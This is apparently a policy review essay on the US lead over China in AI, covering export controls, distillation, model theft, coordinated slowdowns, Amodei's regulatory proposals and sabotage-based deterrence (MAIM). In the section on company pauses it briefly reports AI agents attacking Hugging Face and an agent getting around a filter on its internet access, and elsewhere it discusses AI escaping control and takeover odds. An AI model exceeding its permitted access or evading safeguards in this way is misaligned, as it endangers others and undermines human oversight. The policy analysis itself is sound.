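Foreign chips reduce this advantage to about tenfold. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Some arrive legally. In January 2026 the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, though Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. IFP adds that manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan may be making AI chips for Chinese buyers who use companies in other countries to hide their identity, and that the US government does not enforce its rules against this.

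Smugglers also bring servers into China. US prosecutors have charged a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to the country. Stricter enforcement can help. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

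Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to restricted American chips. US law stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to these companies but does not stop them from using the same chips in foreign data centres. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the other rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

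China's AI companies lack revenue as well as chips. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could not afford American quantities of compute even without export controls. Qian argues that talent does not make up for this, because 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's abundant electricity does not make up for it either, as long as China lacks chips to power. IFP warns that slow permits for power lines and local opposition to data centres may keep American companies from using the chips they can buy, which could narrow the lead.

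*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reported that China's lag could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation has many ordinary uses. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But a company that distills a rival's model without permission can avoid much of the expensive trial and error that went into it. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to send Claude over 16 million messages. Anthropic later accused Alibaba alone of more than 151 million exchanges in three months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities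 taken from American models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. The number of messages indicates how hard companies tried to copy, but it gives little idea of how many months they gained.

American companies now hide most of their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a customer who uses a model to write software still sees its code and many of its actions, and a Chinese company can run the code to find out which answers were good. Resellers in China also sell access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and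 some sell their customers' conversations as training data. If the new safeguards work, the American lead should widen over the coming months, and the amount it widens would measure the effect of distillation much better than any calculation so far.

Stealing a model's weights would hurt the leader far more than distillation, because the thief would have the original model rather than an imperfect imitation that takes more training to produce. IFP thinks well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights from American companies. The thief would still have fewer chips to run the model on and would fall behind again if the leader kept advancing. But if the model could do AI research by itself, the thief could use it to develop a successor. A lead that took years to build could therefore disappear in a day, and benchmarks would not show beforehand that this was about to happen.

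### Could the lead exceed two years?

IFP says that new policies might, in the best case, extend the lead from eight months to more than two years. It expects an end to distillation to add about seven months, a figure it attributes to an industry estimate. It expects tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to add "several months" by raising the compute advantage from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. These controls would have to add more than nine months for the total to exceed two years.

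If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, another tenfold advantage could add about 11 months to the lead, for a total of 26 months. If it grows 50-fold, the same advantage could add 7 months, for a total of 22. The two gains may overlap, because IFP expects chip controls to keep Chinese models small, which would make distillation less useful.

The practical assumptions are harder to accept. Distillation would have to stop almost completely, though even Anthropic expects copiers to find ways around its safeguards. Congress would have to pass several laws, allied governments would have to cooperate or give in to American pressure, and nobody could steal an important model. China would also keep the chips it already has.

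Measured by how long ago America was at China's current level, the lead can grow by at most one month per month, and only if Chinese progress stops entirely. Going from 8 months to 24 would therefore take at least 16 months. The time China needs to reach today's American level could rise to two years sooner, but only if China advanced at a third of the pace America kept over the past eight months. IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation of AI research by 2028, so a two-year lead might arrive only just in time. A lead of a little over a year seems a more realistic goal for good policy.

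### Anthropic's "2028" paper and its critics

Anthropic made a similar case in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and acts against distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it does neither, and China stays within a few months or catches up. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute reinforces itself, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, and AI will increasingly help them do so. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

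Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that as recently as January 2025, Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but the date had now moved to 2028. Ding also thinks AI will take far longer to change economies and armies than Anthropic expects. His research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, found that they took decades to spread. He doesn't expect China to adopt AI faster than America either. Chinese businesses, for example, adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

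Slow adoption matters a great deal for national power, which is Ding's subject. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a dangerous system could cause harm from inside the company that built it, before most businesses had adopted it. Ding also points out that Anthropic, which has complained about distillation, paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. The settlement may make Anthropic's complaints look hypocritical, but it does not show how much Chinese companies gain by copying. He also doubts that a larger American lead would necessarily make AI safer.

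Ding's most practical objection is that export controls may speed up China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience to improve its chips. Suppliers may also reorganize so that future controls no longer apply to them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly wants to sell more chips to China to keep Chinese developers using American technology, though Nvidia would profit from the sales.

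Anthropic replies that China began its big investments in chips years before the controls. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could be growing quickly while Nvidia grows faster, so the falling percentage does not prove that the controls have held Huawei back. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 is stronger evidence for Anthropic's view, because it suggests that China would protect its chipmakers even if Washington sold it more chips. The controls may still have added to China's determination to do so.

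As Ding says, the answer matters more the longer AI takes to arrive. If superintelligence comes by 2030, the controls may provide most of their benefit before China can make competitive chips in large numbers. If it takes ten years or more, or if governments agree to a long moratorium, a Chinese chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers would be a much bigger problem, because it would weaken the controls and make Chinese chips harder for an agreement's inspectors to trace.

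## How far a leader can slow down without being overtaken

If the American lead over China is about seven months, the United States can slow down alone for about seven months before China overtakes it. It might have twelve to fourteen months if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. American companies would have to slow down together to gain even that much time, and they compete with one another as well as with China.

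### The argument for spending a lead

In 2024, Aschenbrenner proposed spending a lead, which means slowing down while still ahead and using the time for safety. As the forum user chanamessinger summarizes the argument in *chanamessinger s shortform*, Aschenbrenner thinks a close race almost certainly ends badly, so he wants the US government to take at least partial control of AI development and protect it with government-level security. He argues that the resulting lead would give America a margin of safety in the most dangerous period and a strong position in negotiations.

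For this to work, five things have to be true:

1. The leader is still ahead when its systems become dangerous.
2. It knows roughly how far ahead it is.
3. It chooses to slow down.
4. The rival does not catch up in the meantime.
5. The time gained is enough to make the systems safe.

If each of these were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

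### The basic limit

Suppose the dangerous level of capability lies K months of full-speed progress ahead of the leader, and the rival is L months behind the leader. A rival that never slows down reaches the dangerous level after K + L months. The leader arrives first only if its own total time, T, is no longer than that:

T ≤ K + L.

At full speed the leader would need K months, so slowing down gains it at most L months.

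This limit is the same however the leader spreads the slowdown. If L = 7 and K = 12, the rival arrives after 19 months. The leader could go at full speed for almost 12 months and then stop for seven, just short of the dangerous level. It could also go at full speed for five months and half speed for the next 14, or at 63% of full speed the whole way. All three plans take 19 months, but the first gives safety researchers seven months with the most advanced models. According to the AI Futures Project, a drawback of capping research compute at a fixed percentage is that most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability.

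A leader would not want to use all seven months of its lead, since it would then reach superintelligence at the same time as its rival. Keeping two months in reserve leaves five for slowing down. If the true lead might be as short as four months, a cautious leader could count on only two.

The United States can raise this limit only by slowing China down, not by racing further ahead first. Qian notes that one obvious way to widen the gap is to push American AI forward, even by using AI to build better AI. Suppose a breakthrough puts the United States three months further ahead. Its lead, L, rises from 7 months to 10, but the time until it reaches the dangerous level, K, falls from 12 months to 9, so China still arrives after 19 months. The United States would have more time near the dangerous level, where research is most useful, but it would have to be ready to stop sooner.

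### A rival that depends on the leader

So far the calculation assumes that China would keep its current pace if America slowed down. But Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones, and they would have less to learn from a slower leader.

Let *a* be the fraction of its present speed that the rival could keep up if the leader stood still, and suppose the rest of its speed rises and falls with the leader's. In T months, the rival covers *a*T months of progress by itself, and learning from the leader's K months of progress brings it another (1 − *a*)K. The leader stays ahead if these add up to no more than K + L, which gives

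T ≤ K + L/*a*.

The leader can now gain at most L/*a* months. For a rival that needs no help, *a* is 1 and the maximum is still seven months. If China would advance only half as fast without American progress to learn from, *a* is 0.5 and the maximum is 14 months.

Published estimates imply that *a* is a little over half. The AI Futures Project estimates the present US lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a seven-month lead, *a* is about 0.58. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following implies about 0.52. No leader has yet slowed down for long enough to test either figure.

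The formula is probably too favorable to the leader when the slowdown is short. Chinese companies could keep distilling existing American models, so their progress would not slow as soon as American progress did. The benefit of giving them less to copy would build up over several months.

China also depends on American chips. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some existing operators need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its foreign compute could increase the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's next model, which people had expected in November,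 may not appear until 2027.

Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, America's advantage in compute would be about 1.8 times larger. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, as ChinaTalk assumes, this would add almost three months. China is unlikely to lose all of this compute, though. US officials will consider the data centres case by case, the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, and middlemen may find compute to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

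### ChinaTalk's two slowdowns

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down without China. In one, the government limits what companies put into AI development, for example by capping their compute or restricting the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects America would lose a substantial part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a leader that gives up half its compute does not lose half its progress. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute shortens the lead by a quarter of that, or about three and a quarter months. The loss happens once, and American compute then grows as before from a lower base.

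A deep cut could still use up the whole lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for improving capability, which the group counts as 10% because some safety research improves capability too. A company that had been using half its compute to improve capability would be cutting that share fivefold and, by the same conversion, would lose about seven and a half months. The loss could also grow over time once AI does much of the research, because a company with less compute would find better methods more slowly.

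In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose learning from American models gives China six months of progress. If American companies hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap, which includes unreleased models, might even widen. American companies would lose some revenue, but their Chinese competitors would not necessarily gain it.

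Holding models back would hurt China most in programming, where its companies seem to have copied the most. MiniMax, which concentrated on getting Claude to write software, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. But some knowledge would still reach rivals through stolen secrets, published research and conversations between researchers. Development inside the companies holding models back would continue at full speed, so dangerous systems would arrive no later. Longer testing protects the public from a bad release, but not from a system that escapes control before release.

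ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. That seems right for a slowdown of several months. It would not hold for a slowdown of several years, which would outlast even the 14-month lag that ChinaTalk estimates if China did no fast-following.

### Losing sight of the rival

A leader might slow down believing it is months ahead, unaware that its best model has already been stolen. The AI Futures Project points out that, with today's weak security, racing to superhuman AI might give China the same capability shortly afterwards. Slowing down while quickly improving security could then give the United States a larger lead when it matters most than racing would.

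The leader also needs to know how fast its rival is moving. This is fairly easy now because Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly. If Beijing told them to keep their best models secret, American estimates of the lead could become unreliable in the middle of a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project says the United States could respond to both dangers by speeding up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. That would work against a rival that catches up gradually, but less well after a theft, because the theft might go unnoticed for months and a company that had stopped training would need time to produce a better model.

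### Competition among American companies

A company that slows down alone must worry about its closest competitor, which is usually American. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports that he thinks the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months. If its closest competitor is two months behind, a company can gain at most two months by itself, even if the country could gain seven.

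Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Companies paused in 2026, but mostly for a few weeks and after something had gone wrong. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around a filter on its internet access. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It's encouraging that companies stop when their own systems misbehave, but using a lead to slow down may require them to stop for months without an incident to prompt them.

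Anthropic came closer to that in November. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the delay would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Google had released four new models since mid-October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though investors may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement. But the delay applied only to training, and Lifland estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

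To use the national lead, American companies would have to slow down together. According to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), the companies would first have to agree on what slowing down means, such as a limit on capability or on the share of compute that goes into new models, and then find a way to check on one another. The government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and impose the agreement on any company that refused to join, because a single major developer that kept racing would leave almost as much risk as before. Some people argue that the president could instead use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. Leicht and Singer saw little interest from President Trump and doubted that Congress would act in time.

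Coordination might be easier if only a few companies mattered, but an agreement that left Google out would probably not hold for long. Google says one of its new models ranks first on an index of programming ability. That casts doubt on Alberto's view, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will find it hard to catch up.

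The government could also order a slowdown. The AI Futures Project believes it could do so today with little preparation, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers for a while. In the slowdown ending of its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, the government uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to move compute from trailing American companies to the leading one. This ends the domestic race and enlarges the lead over China, and the leading company uses the time to build safer systems. The scenario helps show which decisions would have to go right, but it is fiction and gives no evidence that a government would make them. Such a transfer would also give enormous power to one company and the officials who supervise it.

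### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's two 2026 essays contain the most detailed plan from the head of a leading AI company for using a lead to slow down. In September, he proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. In the first, companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

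Next, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. The last step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against distillation and the theft of models.

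Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor America's lead. The claim about commercial advantage is plausible if all the leading companies slow down equally. But America loses some of its lead unless China slows down by as much as America does.

On 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. He proposed five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
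- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit", the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve later ones, would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. An agency could extend the wait substantially.
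- Government would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also supported three bills to tighten controls on chips.

Anthropic immediately adopted its 14-day version as an experiment, exempting safety work. It has also begun working with embedded evaluators and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

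### Too weak, or a gift to China

Lifland considers the plan too weak because he thinks safety needs many years of slowdown and America's lead is much shorter than that. He expects the 60 to 90 day wait to cause a slowdown of three and a half to five months. The United States could slow down that much without being overtaken, but it would gain less than half a year.

The AI Futures Project illustrates how much risk might remain even if a leader used its lead well to slow down. In its example, racing at full speed from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Strict regulation in this example could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. The group chose these numbers for illustration and is highly uncertain about them. On these assumptions, using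 the lead to slow down would be well worth doing but would still be far from safe.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to slow down. He prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. His group had earlier called risk limits for each company the ideal system, but warned that these limits need skilled assessors and that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A cap on compute is cruder but easier to apply equally.

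Other critics distrust the people who would run the system. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic makes the race worse by trying to lead it. Amodei replies that a leading company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei ignores who would control the regulators, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Limits that apply to every frontier company and that outsiders enforce would address Karpf's objection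 better than voluntary promises would, but they would not address Le Pogam's.

Opponents of any slowdown worry most about China. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, interprets this as a fear that China would keep advancing while America held back. 80,000 Hours reports that Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months when he said that every month counts. If this estimate is right, a delay of three and a half to five months would leave America ahead, though perhaps by only a month. The objection is much stronger if the slowdown is longer or the true lead is only four months.

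In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) adds that America could also lose the competition to supply the open models that others build on. Chinese models already lead, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Under Amodei's plan, an owner should be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once anyone can download it. Leavy is probably right that strict rules would discourage American open models, and this could cost the United States influence, especially in developing countries. But having fewer American open models would not bring China much closer to superintelligence. Chinese developers can learn more from a model they can download than from one they can only query, so a powerful American open model would help them catch up.

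## Whether a lead would be decisive, and how a rival might respond

If the United States uses its lead well, it may build a safe superintelligence before anyone builds an unsafe one. China could still build an unsafe one a few months later, and other countries could follow. Being first therefore ends the danger only if the United States can then stop others from building unsafe systems or keep those systems from doing harm.

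The winner could give away its safety methods, which would help if they were easy to adopt and rivals trusted them. It could also use its own AI to defend the world against dangerous systems, though nobody knows whether such a defence would work. The surest option would be to stop other countries from building unsafe AI, by force if necessary. Stopping a country like China would require a decisive strategic advantage.

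### A lead and a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to take complete control of the world. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe it in military terms, as a position so strong that even nuclear-armed rivals could not seriously resist. Delaney's review of the debate, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, addresses the losing side and counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party fell from power or the country stopped being a great power.

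A country can lead without having a decisive advantage. The United States has been months ahead of China in AI for years and still cannot tell China what to do. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to another. China would have a serious advantage if its AI could break into American weapons systems and American AI could neither detect the attack nor repair the damage, but it might have no advantage if a Chinese model merely ranked first on a leaderboard.

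### How a few months could become decisive

The main reason to think that months could be enough is automated AI research. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China when AI systems take over its research and make it ten times faster. When China reaches the same point seven months later, the United States has made 70 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly six years. If Chinese research then speeds up just as much, China is still seven months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times larger than it was.

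Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give a similar answer to Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that either country will get far ahead of the other when they are now so close. Bostrom thought the result would depend on how long the acceleration lasted. If it lasted days or weeks, one project would probably finish alone. If it lasted years, several would probably advance together.

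By the same calculation, if the United States held its AI back for five of the seven months to work on safety, it would have only two months of faster research before China reached the point where the United States had started. It would then be ahead by 20 months of progress at the old pace, instead of 70. A leader may therefore have to choose between more time to make its own AI safe and more power to stop others from building unsafe AI.

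A country that was years ahead could use its AI to break into enemy networks and cut commanders off from their forces. It might locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that almost nothing could get through. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also considers whether superintelligence would greatly increase industrial output and so change which countries are powerful. Hendrycks and Khoja think the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than rivals can respond would matter more than any single weapon.

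### Countermeasures, factories and spies

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even superintelligence would let one nuclear power dominate another. He explains why in a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. With nuclear weapons, a weak country can destroy a strong country's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it, and American superiority has not stopped North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. This casts doubt on the hope that the winner of an AI race could forbid dangerous AI, because China would be much harder to coerce than North Korea.

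To escape this problem, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them in flight. Suppose the rival had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To be 99% sure of getting them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of success against each one. It could never rehearse the whole attack, so it could not be confident in its estimates of these chances.

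AI might avoid the problem by disabling the command system that all the launchers share. Fearon replies that countries can isolate these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now. An attack on the command system would also work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. The weaker side could also deploy decoys, move submarines into large lakes, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

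Fearon also expects physical production to slow the conversion of research into military power. An AI might quickly design a brilliant drone, but people or robots would have to build the factories, and armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. An army cannot fight with six years of research until factories have turned it into weapons. If the rival catches up in research while the leader is still building, the advantage may never become decisive.

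Espionage could close the gap sooner, and the further ahead the United States got, the more China would gain by stealing a model. An article in Lawfare adds that new weapons have historically spread quickly to other countries able to make them, and that digital technology is easier to copy.

Fearon's argument is less reassuring if the leader moves before its rivals have countermeasures in place. He accepts that a delay in countermeasures could matter in conventional war. An AI that cleared every intruder from its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's could greatly strengthen an attack, at least for a time. He also has no answer to an AI that could control generals' minds, though he considers that fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. They compare people guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent with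 gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

That is a good reason to fear a decisive advantage, but a government that plans to protect the world by dominating its rivals needs better evidence that it will be able to. A rival will be frightened if it merely thinks domination is possible. LawAI argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AI threatens deterrence, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins.

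### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical example of such a lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. It lasted 49 months, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave Western Europe some protection against a much larger Soviet army. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes that supplied the city. Those bombers could not carry atomic bombs, and it is hard to know how much the threat influenced Stalin.

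But the United States could not impose its will. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept such control, but the American government never did. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, which might not have been enough to win, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. By the time the United States had a large arsenal, its monopoly was ending.

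American officials also overestimated how much time they had. In 1949, US intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, had given its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Even so, the Soviet Union needed four years to find enough uranium and build the reactors. A country that stole an AI model could use it much sooner if it already had enough chips.

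In some ways, a leader in AI would be better placed than the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons. AI could improve itself, and a company can copy it in minutes, whereas each bomb needs scarce plutonium or uranium. A leader might also be more willing to shut down an enemy's weapons than to bomb its cities. But the leader would be worse off in two other ways. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate, whereas the Soviet Union had none. The leader would also have to worry that its AI might escape and act on its own.

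The American lead over the Soviet Union was about seven times as long as today's American lead in AI, yet it was not decisive. A lead in AI would be decisive only if automated research turned a few months into a much larger gap and the leader could convert that research into usable power before others caught up.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival that expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage has good reason to act first. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that states would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

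Wildeford and Delaney restate the reasoning with the United States as leader and China as rival. In their version, China believes that an American superintelligence would dominate it, so it would rather risk war than let the United States finish building one. The United States would rather accept limits on its AI than fight China. Both countries therefore hold back from building superintelligence, and neither attacks.

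The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks suggests that one red line could be thousands of AIs doing AI research entirely by themselves, because that is the most plausible route to a sudden and overwhelming lead.

Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state threatens to disrupt a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could replace it with verifiable arrangements.

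If it worked, MAIM could gain time without a treaty or a large lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) does not count it as racing, because each side's threats slow the other down. But MAIM would be a serious problem for a leader acting alone. A leader that stopped just short of the dangerous level to work on safety would give its rival several months to attack, and the rival might be unable to tell whether the leader was making its AI safe or preparing the final step.

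### Could threats of sabotage work?

MAIM works only if each side can tell how far the other has got. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is possible, because the best models need enormous data centres and most AI companies have weak security. But a satellite can find a data centre without revealing what its chips are doing. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), notes that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after training. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country might hide its data centres underground or divide the work among many sites.

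Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out its threat, so its rival has less reason to take the threat seriously.

Sabotage also has to do enough damage. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other, but the sabotage only slowed AI development and never stopped it. Blocking the supply of chips might do more, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block it for months or years.

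*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage may give it little reason to stop.

Suppose winning is worth W to a state, sabotage has a probability p of stopping its project, and being sabotaged has a cost C beyond the loss of the project. If halting counts as zero, racing is worthwhile whenever

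(1 − p) × W > p × C.

If C, the cost to the state of being sabotaged, is zero, the state should race even when sabotage is 99% likely to succeed. If sabotage is 90% likely to succeed, stopping is worthwhile only when C is more than a ninth of W, the value of winning. When a state thinks it could win lasting control of the world, imposing a cost that large probably means attacking much more than its data centres. Threatening such attacks carries a far greater risk of war than threatening the data centres alone.

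Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even if they failed to stop the race. A state would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and it might avoid the most dangerous kinds of research, which could gain some time. This claim is much weaker than the claim that MAIM would keep both countries from building superintelligence.

The red line is another weak point. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack, but AI will probably take over research gradually, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis also worries that the last stage might be too quick for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, and they argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried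 to find out how destructive it would have to be. But a country might not notice a rival going from automating 80% of its AI research to automating 90%, whereas it would notice at once if a cyberattack shut down its power grid.

The same American policy could also discourage China from sabotaging American AI. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, the threat MAIM relies on would not be credible.

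MAIM also conflicts with good security. A leader needs to protect its models from theft, but Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects so well that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile strikes.

Critics of MAIM have proposed other ways to keep the peace. Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder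 to disrupt instead of racing for a first-mover advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, a country might be able to "ride out" a rival's success without being conquered.

### Preventive war and Taiwan

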